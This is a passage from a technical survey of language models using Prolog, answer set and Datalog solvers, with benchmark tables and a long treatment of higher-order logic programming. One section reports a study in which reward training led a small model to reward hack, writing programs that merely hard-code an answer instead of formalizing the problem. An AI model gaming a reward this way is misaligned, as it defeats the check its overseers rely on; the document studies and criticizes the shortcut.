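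As noted earlier, a "not" inside a rule in this dataset concerns only the facts stated at the outset, while a "not" in the statement to be judged has its ordinary closed-world meaning. In one problem, the statement to judge is "Charlie is smart". The text never states that Charlie is dull, although its rules imply it. Under two other rules, anyone who is not dull is kind, and anyone kind is smart. Charlie therefore counts as "not dull", which makes him kind and so smart, and the right answer is "true". With ordinary negation as failure, Prolog would derive that Charlie is dull, the first of these two rules would not apply, and the answer would be "false".

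No reader could guess this convention from the English, so Mensfelt and colleagues explained it in every prompt. They told the translating model to record each stated fact twice, for example as `bad(harry)` and `initially(bad, harry)`, and to check every "not" in a rule against the second list:

```
kind(X)  :- \+ initially(dull, X).
smart(X) :- kind(X).
```

They compared three setups. In the first, the model had to answer with a single word. In the second, it could reason at length first. GPT-4.1 has no such mode, so they used OpenAI's o4-mini there instead. In the third, the model wrote a program and Prolog did the inference. The table gives averages per problem, and its token counts include both input and output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

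| Setup | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one-word answer | 98.8% | 849 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 100% | 957 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1, one-word answer | 76.2% | 655 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8% | 1,548 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100% | 1,189 | 4.2 |

GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 76% to 100%, but the solver was not the only cause. Without Prolog, GPT-4.1 gave one-word answers as instructed, which left no room to work anything out, whereas writing a program gave it about 300 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often included an explanation despite the instruction, which may be partly why its score without Prolog was so high.

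Only 21 of the 400 problems test the convention. Ordinary negation would give the opposite answer in 6 of them and make Prolog search endlessly in the other 15. All five of Sonnet's errors with one-word answers were on these 21 problems, as was o4-mini's only error. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore collected 200 more problems like these, each taking four or five steps.

| Setup on the harder set | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
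|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 95% | 1,345 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 1,548 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 94% | 2,070 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 99% | 1,192 | 3.1 |

The solver clearly helps here. The translating model applies the convention when it writes the rules, and Prolog then follows those rules at every step. A model that reasons in prose has to apply the convention again at each "not", and o4-mini reverted to the ordinary meaning in the problem about Charlie.

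The result has two weaknesses. The right answer to all 200 problems is "false", so a system that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. The prompt also gave the translating model a recipe, with examples of correct and incorrect code, so people had already solved the hardest part of the translation, working out what "not" meant and how to write it in Prolog.

Whether Prolog saves tokens depends on the alternative. On the 400 problems, Sonnet used about 50% more tokens with Prolog than when reasoning in prose, and its score was perfect both ways. GPT-4.1 with Prolog used about a quarter fewer tokens than o4-mini and took less than half the time.

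### Longer proofs and larger searches

Five steps is short for a proof about a tax rule or a safety case. To test longer proofs, Wang and colleagues used software to build each proof, then had a language model turn its premises into a story. They don't explicitly name the model they tested, but it appears to have been GPT-5, since they later classify GPT-5's wrong answers.

| Steps needed | Prose reasoning | With solver |
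|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The abstract reports "76.7% accuracy retention" for the solver on the longest proofs, against 62.2% for prose. Each figure is the accuracy in the last row divided by the accuracy in the first.

A solver doesn't get less reliable as a proof gets longer, so the decline in the right-hand column must come mainly from translation. Wang and colleagues found that with more premises, the model more often defined the same predicate twice or used it inconsistently. If one formula has `measures_precisely` and the next has `measures_ingredients_precisely`, the solver treats them as different predicates, and the proof fails.

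On the longest problems, the solver pipeline's accuracy varied widely with the correct answer, which the overall accuracy does not show. The pipeline was right 98% of the time when the answer was "undetermined", but only 58% when it was "true" and 56% when it was "false". A broken proof would produce this pattern, because a solver reports "undetermined" when it can prove a statement neither true nor false. Prose reasoning showed the same pattern more strongly, with 94% for "undetermined", 43% for "true" and 29% for "false".

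Irrelevant rules also lowered accuracy more for prose reasoning than for reasoning with the solver. Wang and colleagues added rules and facts that led to unrelated conclusions to problems of six to nine steps. As they added more, accuracy fell from 83% to 77% in prose and from 87% to 84% with the solver. Adding copies of facts and rules with other people's names made little difference to either.

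The way Wang and colleagues made these problems could overstate or understate the solver's advantage. Each text began as a set of formulas, so it is easier to turn back into formulas than ordinary writing is, and they describe the solver's advantage as an upper bound for this reason. But they also discarded every problem on which a language model's own answer disagreed with the solver's, which would have removed some of the problems that are hardest to solve in prose.

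Answer set programs require a search rather than a single chain of steps, and language models without a solver did much worse on them. Ren and colleagues gave 14 language models 1,000 generated programs and asked for a complete stable model of each. The average score was 23%. On variants of 47 classic programs, such as Sudoku and job scheduling, the average was 9%, and the best language model, o3-mini, reached 26%. Negation again caused much of the difficulty. The language models solved 56% of the generated programs that had no negation of any kind and 19% of the others.

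An answer set solver produced the reference answers, so on this test a solver is right by definition. The scores therefore show how much inference a solver can save a model that already has the program, but not whether the model could have written the program from a description. DeepSeek-R1 found a stable model for 82% of the programs in formal notation but only 30% of those in English. Ren and colleagues suggest that such drops may occur partly because answers in English are hard to match to the formal reference.

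### Swapping the nouns

A solver treats predicate names as arbitrary labels, so changing the subject of a problem should not affect its inference. A language model that reasons in prose may instead rely on common associations. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this with 81 problems from FOLIO, a collection of English logic problems. Earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns in these problems with implausible ones, without changing which conclusions follow. Bansal and colleagues ran both versions through LINC and through plain prompting, taking a majority vote over ten attempts in every case. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the swap.

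| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85% → 44% | 88% → 62% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% → 48% | 93% → 73% | 60% → 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 65% | 88% → 86% | 67% → 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% → 73% | 93% → 90% | 69% → 67% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% → 81% | 89% → 90% | 70% → 74% |

The swap hardly changed LINC's accuracy, while direct answers lost between 11 and 41 points. Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that LINC is more robust, but that is not a reason to prefer it on these problems, because chain-of-thought was still more accurate than LINC with every model after the swap. With three of the five models, chain-of-thought's accuracy was also about as steady as LINC's.

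Most of LINC's errors came from translating problems into logic. A model might write `Dog` in one formula and `CuteDog` in another without adding that every cute dog is a dog. Readers supply that premise without noticing, but Prover9 uses only the formulas it is given, so it answers "uncertain". Asking the model to explain each formula before writing it raised LINC's accuracy by 1 to 10 points on the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, but chain-of-thought was still more accurate.

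Bansal and colleagues also tried returning Prover9's error messages to the model, as Logic-LM does with its solvers. More of the formulas then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them misstated the text. They note that Pan and colleagues had seen the same with Logic-LM. The model can remove an error by replacing the malformed formula with a well-formed one that means something else. The first attempts in the PrologMCP experiments all ran, so those experiments offer no evidence on whether its repair tools avoid this problem.

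### Programs that leave the solver nothing to do

A high score with a solver doesn't prove that the solver did the reasoning. Mellgren and colleagues trained a small model on school arithmetic, and it used Prolog only for the last calculation. For each of 1,750 problems, the model wrote several answers, and the training strengthened those that earned the most reward. A program that outputs a result worked out in prose earns the full reward for correctness, so the training did little to encourage reasoning in Prolog. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

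They also trained the same model to imitate reference programs for the same problems. When each model had a single attempt per problem, 64% of the imitation-trained model's programs passed the structural test described earlier, but only 22% gave the right answer. The model trained by reward got 85% right, but only about 1% of its programs passed the structural test. Reward training therefore made the model much better at solving arithmetic problems, but not at formalizing them. These comparisons don't isolate Prolog's contribution, because that would require training the same model by reward to answer in prose alone.

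Penalizing the shortcut worked only with the right prompt. One version of the reward cut the credit for structure to a fifth when a program simply assigned a number as its answer. With a minimal prompt, this had no effect, and fewer than 1% of programs passed the structural test. With the same reward and the self-review prompt mentioned earlier, most programs passed. A stricter prompt required the model to turn every number in the problem into a named fact. With that prompt and up to twenty attempts, 95% of programs passed even under the simpler reward, but only 67% of the answers were right.

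Larger models seldom hard-coded an answer in this way in the tests by Amonkar and colleagues. But Mensfelt and colleagues and Wang and colleagues don't report how often it happened in their own experiments, and accuracy alone can't always reveal it. GPT-4.1 got 76% of the PARARULE-Plus problems right with one-word answers, so it could not have reached 100% by copying those answers into Prolog. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 99% of the time without Prolog, so programs that copied its answers would have scored almost the same as programs that derived them.

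### Is a solver worth it when prose scores as well?

If a reasoning model gets 99% of these problems right without help, a solver seems to add little except overhead. The data support this for problems of up to five steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5 did about equally well with or without the solver, and on FOLIO the smaller models did better when they reasoned in prose.

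The benchmarks make the objection stronger, because most of them suit solvers unusually well. Software generated the texts in ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and PARARULE-Plus from formal rules, so every sentence has a formula that fits it, and Wang and colleagues chose problems for their clear, unambiguous sentences. Ordinary prose, such as a real contract, is harder to translate because it wasn't generated from formulas. If a solver adds almost nothing on these benchmarks, it is unlikely to add more accuracy on short problems in ordinary prose.

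The solver's lead on long proofs, unusual conventions and answer set programs counts against the objection, but newer models may have narrowed that lead. Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 is behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model should reason better in prose, but it should also be better at translating problems into the solver's language, so these studies can't show which approach gains more as models improve.

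Defenders of solvers can reply that, even when scores are equal, a solver gives the reader a derivation in which every step follows from the formulas by a fixed rule, whereas a model reasoning in prose can reach the right answer through a wrong step. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had to put five vehicles in order of age. Told that the limousine is older than the sedan, the model wrote that this makes the limousine newer, but still chose the right answer. The benchmark counts this as a success, but someone who relied on the written reasoning would come away with a false belief about the limousine.

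A translating model could misread the same sentence, but the error would be easier to find because Wang and colleagues' prompts require the model to write each formula next to the sentence it translates. A reader could compare `limousine > sedan` with "The limousine is older than the sedan" without following the rest of the argument.

That advantage is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. They scored only the final answers and did not compare how many readers found the same mistake in a prose argument and in a Prolog derivation. When a program merely states its answer, the derivation is a single line with no reasoning to inspect.

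## Are Prolog's higher-order predicates really higher-order?

A reader can check a Prolog derivation only if every line has a logical meaning. Plain rules and facts have one, but Prolog programs also use meta-predicates, which take a goal, a predicate or a statement as an argument. Programmers call these "higher-order" because they pass one predicate to another, but they are not higher-order in the logician's sense, which requires quantification over properties or relations. The table applies seven of them to the shop's refund program.

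| Predicate | Example | What Prolog does |
|---|---|---|
| `call/N` (N is the number of arguments) | `call(days(kettle), D)` | Runs `days(kettle, D)`, so D becomes 12 |
| `maplist` | `maplist(on_time, [kettle, lamp])` | Runs `on_time` on each item in the list; fails here because the lamp has no recorded return |
| `findall` | `findall(X, refund(X), L)` | Collects the answers in a list, so L becomes `[kettle]` |
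| `setof` | `setof(X, refund(X), L)` | Does the same, but sorts the list, removes duplicates and fails if there are no answers |
| `forall` | `forall(clearance(X), final_sale(X))` | Succeeds unless it finds a clearance item that it cannot show to be final sale |
| `clause` | `clause(final_sale(X), B)` | Looks up the rule's conditions, so B becomes `clearance(X)` |
| `assertz` | `assertz(clearance(kettle))` | Adds a fact to the program while it runs |

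The simplest of Prolog's higher-order predicates is `call`. *Calling higher-order terms*, from the manual of the related language Mercury, explains that `call` appends the extra arguments to those already present and runs the result. Smith (2000), in *Higher_Order.PL*, builds `call` from ordinary list operations. These turn `days(kettle)` into the list `[days, kettle]`, then `[days, kettle, D]`, and finally the goal `days(kettle, D)`, without quantifying over properties.

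### Passing a predicate by name

In 1982, David H. D. Warren, the author of an early Prolog compiler, argued that Prolog needed no extension to pass predicates as arguments, because first-order clauses could already do it. Suppose a company wants one rule for "two steps up", which it can use for bosses, mothers or anything else:

```
twice(P, X, Z) :- call(P, X, Y), call(P, Y, Z).
```

The translation replaces `call` with an ordinary predicate, `apply`, and adds a clause for each predicate that someone might pass:

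```
twice(P, X, Z) :- apply(P, X, Y), apply(P, Y, Z).

apply(reports_to, X, Y) :- reports_to(X, Y).
apply(mother, X, Y)     :- mother(X, Y).

reports_to(ann, bruno).
reports_to(bruno, chen).
```

The query `twice(reports_to, ann, Z)` becomes two goals, `apply(reports_to, ann, Y)` and `apply(reports_to, Y, Z)`. The clause for `reports_to` turns the first into `reports_to(ann, Y)`, which binds Y to `bruno`, and the second then binds Z to `chen`. Throughout, P stands for a name, just as X stands for a person. In first-order logic, the name `reports_to` and the relation `reports_to` are different symbols with the same spelling, and the `apply` clause connects them.

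Warren treated lambda expressions, which define a predicate without naming it, in the same way. To pass "is older than Ann" as an argument, the programmer names it `older_than(ann)` and adds the clause `apply(older_than(Y), X) :- older(X, Y)`. Warren considered lambda expressions a convenient notation that added no power, and he doubted that building them into Prolog would make programs faster.

Warren was right that the translation works, but that doesn't mean programmers should have to write it. Miller (1993) argues in *Abstractions in Logic Programs* that Horn clauses don't provide higher-order programming naturally, and that implementers generally make up for this and other gaps by adding nonlogical primitives. Prolog's `call` is also weaker than Warren's `apply` in one respect. If a user asks which relation holds between Ann and Bruno, `apply(P, ann, bruno)` binds P to `reports_to`,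 whereas `call(P, ann, bruno)` stops with an error because P has no value yet.

### HiLog and the range of its variables

HiLog, which Weidong Chen, Michael Kifer and a different Warren, David S. Warren, described in 1993, lets a variable stand where the predicate normally goes. Two rules can then define "following links any number of times" for every relation at once:

```
closure(R)(X, Y) :- R(X, Y).
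closure(R)(X, Y) :- R(X, Z), closure(R)(Z, Y).
```

With these rules, `closure(link)` gives the railway routes and `closure(reports_to)` gives everyone above a given employee. This looks like higher-order logic, but XSB's *From HiLog to Prolog*, from the manual of a Prolog system that accepts the notation, explains that `X(a, b)` is only shorthand for `apply(X, a, b)`. The upper rule is therefore an ordinary Horn clause:

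```
apply(closure(R), X, Y) :- apply(R, X, Y).
```

The syntax is higher-order, but the semantics is first-order. Because `closure` is a function symbol, a query that leaves `R` unbound may bind it to `closure(closure(link))` and then to ever deeper terms without end.

In HiLog, the variable R ranges over names, including compound ones such as `closure(link)`, and each name stands for whatever relation the program gives it. In higher-order Datalog, which Charalambidis and colleagues studied in 2019, R can also stand for relations that the program doesn't name. In one of their examples, a predicate `p` holds only of `a`, and a rule makes `q` true of any relation R that holds of `b`. So `q` is true of the relation that holds of `b` alone and of the one that holds of both `a` and `b`, although the program names neither. In HiLog, the same rule makes `q` true of nothing, because the only named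 relation that could qualify, `p`, doesn't hold of `b`.

This can change the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the records describe Ann and Ben in the same terms, and a user asks whether Ben has any property that Ann lacks. A HiLog program answers no. In higher-order logic the answer is yes for any two different people, because being Ben is itself a property. Some problems need this wider range of properties.

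The shop's promise that a replacement keeps every entitlement of the original does not need it. In HiLog, one rule is enough:

```
P(replacement) :- entitlement(P), P(original).
```

The rule covers every entitlement that the program names, including any that the shop adds next year. It does not cover unnamed entitlements, but a customer could hardly claim one anyway.

In XSB, a variable in the predicate position matches only names that the programmer has declared as HiLog symbols, so even a named predicate can fall outside the variable's range. If `reports_to` is declared and `mentors` is not, then `X(ann, bruno)` matches `reports_to(ann, bruno)` but not `mentors(ann, bruno)`, although the two facts have the same form.

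### Why "most" is not first-order

"All students passed" and "some students passed" have simple first-order formulas, but "most students passed" has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) treats "most" as a relation between two sets. If A is the set of students and B is the set of people who passed, then most A are B exactly when

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|,

that is, when more students passed than did not. Zimmermann (2007), in a teaching handout on the work of Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper, lists "most" and "more than half" among the English expressions that standard first-order logic cannot express. Barwise and Cooper made the case in 1981.

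"Most students passed" is easy to express in first-order logic for a class of known size. In a class of five, it means that at least three different students passed, which takes three uses of "there is". But no single first-order formula works for classes of every size, because a formula can compare only as many individuals at once as it has nested quantifiers. A formula with ten nested quantifiers cannot distinguish a class in which ten students passed and eleven failed from one in which eleven passed and ten failed, because any ten students picked from one class can be matched with ten from the other who had the same results. Yet "most students passed" is false of the first class and true of the second. A formula with more nested quantifiers fails in the same way on a larger class.

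Another way to see the problem is to imagine a machine that reads down the class list once, one student's result at a time. To test "all", it only has to record whether it has seen a failure. To test whether an even number passed, it can alternate between two states. To test "most", it has to track the difference between passes and failures, which can grow without limit, so no fixed number of states is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Johan van Benthem's result that first-order logic defines exactly those quantifiers that a machine with finitely many states can test regardless of the order of the list and without cycling through several states. First-order logic therefore cannot define "an even number" or "most". Testing "most" requires a machine with a stack, on which passes and failures can cancel each other out.

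A new quantifier meaning "for most things" would not help either. "Most students passed" might become "for most things x, if x is a student, then x passed". In a database with five students and twenty courses, this is true even if every student failed, because the conditional is true of all twenty courses simply because they are not students. The quantifier has to compare the students who passed with the students who did not, so it needs both the set of students and the set of things that passed.

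### Counting derivations instead of students

Prolog can still compute the answer, because `findall` turns a set into a list. A list is an individual, like the kettle or the number 12, so a first-order program can measure its length. In the following program, a student passes by doing well enough in either the exam or the coursework.

```
passed(S) :- exam_ok(S).
passed(S) :- coursework_ok(S).

student(ann).  student(ben).  student(cara).
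student(dev).  student(eve).
exam_ok(ann).        exam_ok(ben).
coursework_ok(ann).  coursework_ok(ben).

most_passed :-
    findall(S, student(S), All),
    findall(S, (student(S), passed(S)), Passes),
    length(All, N), length(Passes, P),
    P > N - P.
```

The last line copies the definition of "most", with P for the number of students who passed and N − P for the rest. Only Ann and Ben passed, so the answer should be "false". But Prolog can derive each pass in two ways, and `findall` adds an entry for every derivation. The list of passes is therefore `[ann, ann, ben, ben]`, which has length four, and Prolog answers "true" because 4 > 1.

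All four derivations are valid, but counting them as if they were students is a mistake. If the school deletes the coursework rule, the same students pass, yet the answer changes to "false". The result of `findall` therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the rules as well as on what they entail.

Replacing the second `findall` with `setof` repairs the program. The list is then `[ann, ben]`, and since 2 is not greater than 3, the answer is "false". But `setof` fails when there are no answers, so a rule for "fewer than half passed" written in the same way would fail if nobody passed, when it should succeed. Using `findall` and then `sort`, which also removes duplicates, avoids this. If the program stores marks as `mark(S, M)`, the goal `setof(S, mark(S, M), L)` returns a separate list for each mark, and the programmer has to write `M^mark(S, M)` to get a single list. Neither `setof` nor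 `sort` catches the duplicate if the records list the same student under two names.

### What these predicates do to a proof

Even a correct count depends on the closed-world assumption. `findall` collects everything the program can derive, which includes everything true only if the records are complete. If the school has not yet entered Cara's exam result, "false" is premature, because a pass would mean that three of the five students had passed. Prolog's derivation proves only that Ann and Ben passed. To check the answer, a reader also needs some reason to think that Cara, Dev and Eve did not, and assurance that the class has no sixth student.

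`assertz` causes worse trouble, because it changes the premises during the proof. Consider this query to the refund program:

```
?- refund(kettle), assertz(clearance(kettle)), refund(kettle).
```

The first goal succeeds, the second makes the kettle a clearance item, and the third then fails, although it is identical to the first. In logic, "A and A" is true whenever A is, but here the first and third goals run against different programs. Prolog also keeps the added fact when it abandons the line of search that added it. A later answer may therefore depend on a fact from an abandoned search, and a reader who compares the original program with the shop's policy won't see that fact.

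The cut, written `!`, is not a meta-predicate, but it also interferes with the logical reading. It tells Prolog to keep the choices it has made so far and try no further rules for the current goal. A museum that admits pensioners free and charges everyone else 10 might have this program:

```
fee(X, 0) :- pensioner(X), !.
fee(_, 10).

pensioner(ann).
```

The query `fee(ann, F)` correctly gives 0. But the query `fee(ann, 10)` wrongly succeeds, because 10 does not match the 0 in the upper rule, so Prolog never reaches the cut and goes on to the lower rule. Read as logic, the lower rule means that everybody pays 10, which is false. The program works only if the user asks what Ann pays, not whether she pays 10. This matters for PrologMCP because all its queries are yes-or-no questions.

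A server could reject any program whose text contains `assertz` or a cut. It would also have to restrict `call`, since a program can build the goal `assertz(clearance(kettle))` from a list, as Smith's code does with its goals, and then run it.

`clause`, by contrast, can make checking easier. It returns a rule's conditions, so a programmer can use it to write a short Prolog interpreter that records each rule it applies and so produces a proof tree. For a plain Horn program, each branch ends in a fact. A goal such as `\+ final_sale(kettle)` has no branch to record, because it succeeds when Prolog searches for a proof of `final_sale(kettle)` and finds none.

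### Giving reasons for a "not"

A system called s(CASP) replaces that failed search with a successful one. It runs answer set programs backwards from the query, as Prolog does, and Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how it generates rules for when each predicate does *not* hold. It starts from Clark's "if and only if" reading, negates both sides, and moves the negation inwards, so that "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B". For final sale and clearance in the refund program, the new rules amount to this:

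```
not final_sale(X) :- not clearance(X).
not clearance(X)  :- X \= lamp.
```

Here `\=` means "is different from". Both rules apply to the kettle, so "not final sale" now has a proof that a reader can follow like any other.

These rules also work when X has no value yet. For a query about which items are not final sale, s(CASP) returns the condition that X is different from the lamp and applies it to the rest of the query. Reversing the conditions of the refund rule, which led Prolog to deny the customer her refund, should therefore not do so in s(CASP).

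s(CASP) gives a tree of reasons for each answer and can print it in English. By default it prints "there is no evidence that" for `not` and "it is not the case that" for strong negation, but programmers can replace these phrases with their own. In one of Arias and colleagues' examples, "there is no evidence that 'home' holds" becomes "Bob does not stay at home", which no longer shows which kind of negation was used.

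One test of s(CASP) used a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For a query about ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, the program had 1,024 stable models, because treatments unrelated to the query could be included or left out. s(CASP) builds only the part of a model that the query needs, and it answered in 0.35 seconds. xclingo, which works through every model and gives no reasons for negated statements, took nearly two minutes. Producing the reasons slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%. These figures come from a single query, but they suggest that the time it takes to produce an explanation need not be an obstacle.

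The explanation for the drug includes the line that there is no evidence of danger, because there is no evidence that the patient has a history of angioedema (a kind of swelling), is pregnant, or is planning to be. A doctor can see which facts to confirm, but the line would be the same if nobody had asked the patient about them. *Towards Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes the negated statements in an s(CASP) answer as non-provable, which is weaker than false.

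The tree may also leave out reasons. In another example from Arias and colleagues, an eye clinic's program rejects laser surgery for a patient called Peter. He is short of money and is getting a corrective lens. Either fact would justify the rejection, but the tree gives only the first. Shorter display settings also omit the generated rules, which Arias and colleagues acknowledge a reader needs to understand every detail.

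A small first-order proof checker is not enough to verify such a tree. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains that the interpreter does not follow the inference rules of first-order logic. Judging whether its answers are sound requires considering the generated negative rules, the consistency checks the compiler adds and the evaluation procedure together.

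The interpreter departs from first-order inference partly to handle circular rules, such as those in the hospital rota. If a user asks whether Ann is on call, s(CASP) will find that she is because there is no evidence that Ben is. It will find no evidence for Ben because "it is assumed" that Ann is on call. It will also find an equally good justification tree for Ben being on call. An s(CASP) answer is part of one stable model, so it shows that a statement can be true but not that it must be.

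To prove that Ann must be on call, one would query for a model in which she is not, and the query would have to fail. For the rota it succeeds, so whether she is on call remains open. When such a query does fail, the conclusion again rests on a search that found nothing, and s(CASP) produces no justification tree for it.

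## Which problems need quantification over relations, and what does it cost?

Passing a predicate by name is enough when the program names every predicate that matters. It is not enough for "Some critics admire only one another", which concerns a group of critics that nobody has named. Philosophers call this the Geach-Kaplan sentence, after Peter Geach and David Kaplan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) gives W. V. Quine's formula for it, which refers to a set of critics. With a variable X for a property in place of the set, the formula becomes:

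∃X ( ∃u X(u) ∧ ∀u (X(u) → critic(u)) ∧ ∀u ∀v (X(u) ∧ admires(u, v) → X(v) ∧ u ≠ v) )

This means that there is a property X such that somebody has X, only critics have X, and anyone who has X admires only other people who have X. The formula belongs to second-order logic, the lowest level of higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for properties and relations of individuals but not for properties of properties.

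The formula is slightly weaker than the English sentence. If one critic admires nobody, the formula is true because she can be the group's only member, but nobody would describe her by saying that some critics admire only one another. A translator can fix this by adding the condition that at least one member admires somebody.

Quine thought the sentence was about a set. George Boolos replied in the 1980s that English has its own plural quantifiers, such as "there are some critics such that", and that using them does not commit a speaker to the existence of sets. The dispute makes little difference to a solver, because logicians can translate a theory of plurals into a theory of second-order properties and back. But plurals do affect the choice of predicates. "Alice and Bob are hungry" means that each of them is hungry, but "the students form a circle" does not mean that each student forms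 a circle, so `form_circle` has to apply to the group.

### An endless line of critics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plural Quantification* outlines Kaplan's proof that no first-order formula is equivalent to the sentence. The proof uses arithmetic, but it can also be told with an endless line of critics numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Critic 0 admires everybody, including himself, and every other critic admires only the one just before. No critics in this line admire only one another, because a group that includes critic 7 must also include critic 6, then critic 5, and so on down to critic 0, who admires himself.

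We take all the first-order sentences true of this line and add a new name, c, with the sentences "c is not critic 0", "c is not critic 1" and so on. First-order logic can pick out each critic by description. Critic 0 is the one who admires himself, critic 1 is the other critic who admires critic 0, and so on. Any finite selection of these sentences can be true together, since c can be further along the line than any critic the selection mentions. All the sentences can therefore be true together by compactness, which also showed that no first-order formula defines `route`.

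So there is a longer line that also contains critics without a number. Each unnumbered critic admires only the critic just before, who is also unnumbered, so these critics admire only one another. The Geach-Kaplan sentence is therefore true of the longer line and false of the original, although both lines satisfy the same first-order sentences about who admires whom.

### Testing a finite list

The proof needs infinitely many critics. For a finite list, an answer set program can test the sentence by guessing a group and checking it:

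```
critic(ann).  critic(ben).  critic(cara).  critic(dev).
admires(ann, ben).   admires(ben, ann).
admires(cara, dev).  admires(dev, dev).

in(X)  :- critic(X), not out(X).
out(X) :- critic(X), not in(X).

group :- in(X), admires(X, Y).
:- not group.
:- in(X), admires(X, Y), not in(Y).
:- in(X), admires(X, X).
```

The rules for `in` and `out` work like the hospital rota and produce all 16 ways of dividing four critics. A rule without a conclusion is a constraint, which discards every model that meets its conditions. The constraints here discard any group in which nobody admires anybody, or in which a member admires himself or an outsider. One stable model is left, with Ann and Ben in the group, so the sentence is true. If no stable model were left, the sentence would be false.

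The same method works for many other sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), Ronald Fagin proved in 1974 that, over finite structures, second-order formulas that begin "there is a relation such that" and continue with a first-order condition express exactly the problems in NP. Answer set programs under brave reasoning also capture NP.

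The Geach-Kaplan sentence doesn't even require guessing. A Datalog program with stratified negation can rule out every critic who admires himself, a non-critic or somebody already ruled out, and then check whether any remaining critic admires somebody. This works because combining two groups of critics who admire only other members of their own group gives another such group, so there is always a largest one.

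### Proving something about every number

An answer set solver needs a finite list, so it cannot test a claim about all natural numbers. Consider the two rules for addition again, where s(X) is the number after X:

```
plus(X, 0, X).
plus(X, s(Y), s(Z)) :- plus(X, Y, Z).
```

The query `plus(0, Y, Y)` asks which numbers stay the same when added to 0. Prolog answers 0, then 1, then 2, and never finishes. A mathematician would use induction instead, which second-order logic states in a single axiom, with y⁺ for the number after y:

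∀X ( X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y⁺)) → ∀y X(y) )

Let X be the property of staying the same when added to 0. By the upper rule, 0 has this property. By the lower rule, if y has it, so does y⁺. Every number therefore has it, which completes the proof.

First-order theories of arithmetic replace the second-order induction axiom with a separate axiom for each formula. This proof needs only one of them. But together they cover only the properties that some formula defines, and being one of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is not among them. First-order axioms therefore always allow additional "numbers". The second-order axiom excludes them because X can stand for any property, including that of being an ordinary number.

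The hard part of an induction is often choosing the property X. Sometimes the property a mathematician wants to prove does not carry over from each number to the next, and she has to find a stronger one that does.

### A tour of the stations

A route that takes a railway inspector to every station exactly once, using only direct links, is a Hamiltonian path. Charalambidis and colleagues (2025) use this problem to illustrate higher-order Datalog, in which variables can stand for relations.

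They classify predicates by order. Individuals have order 0, a predicate of individuals such as `link` has order 1, and a predicate that takes `link` as an argument has order 2. In general, a predicate's order is one more than the highest order among its arguments. In k-order Datalog, predicates have at most order k and variables at most order k − 1, so ordinary Datalog is first-order Datalog. Here is the core of their second-order program, adapted to stations:

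```
tour(X, Y) :- ordering(Ord), first(Ord, X), last(Ord, Y),
              subset(succ(Ord), link).

succ(Ord, X, Y)        :- Ord(X, Y), not nsequential(Ord, X, Y).
nsequential(Ord, X, Y) :- Ord(X, Z), Ord(Z, Y).

subset(P, Q)    :- not nonsubset(P, Q).
nonsubset(P, Q) :- P(X, Y), not Q(X, Y).
```

`Ord` occurs in the conditions of the `tour` rule but not in its conclusion, so the conditions are read as beginning "there is a relation Ord such that". Further rules define `ordering`, which requires `Ord` to arrange all the stations in a single line, and `first` and `last`, which identify the ends of that line. `succ(Ord)` is the relation between each station and the next one in line. The last condition requires a link for every such pair. Datalog has no "for all" in its conditions, so `subset` instead requires that no counterexample exist.

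Suppose the only stations are Ash, Birch and Cedar, with links from Ash to Birch and from Birch to Cedar. Three stations form nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations between them, and six of these arrange the stations in a line. One puts Ash before Birch, Birch before Cedar, and Ash before Cedar. Birch comes between Ash and Cedar, so `succ(Ord)` leaves out that pair and contains the other two. Both are links, so `tour(ash, cedar)` is true. Each of the other five arrangements includes a step with no link. In HiLog, `Ord` could stand only for a relation that the program names, and this program names no such ordering.

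### What each order buys and costs

In 2019, Charalambidis and colleagues showed that second-order Datalog programs without negation capture exponential time on ordered databases, and that each further order adds another exponential. The 2025 results allow negation and do not need an ordered database, because a program can find an ordering, as the tour program does.

| Order of the program | Well-founded semantics | Stable models, brave | Stable models, cautious |
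|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of P (polynomial time) | NP | co-NP |
| 2 | EXP | NEXP | co-NEXP |
| k + 1 | k-EXP | k-NEXP | co-(k-NEXP) |

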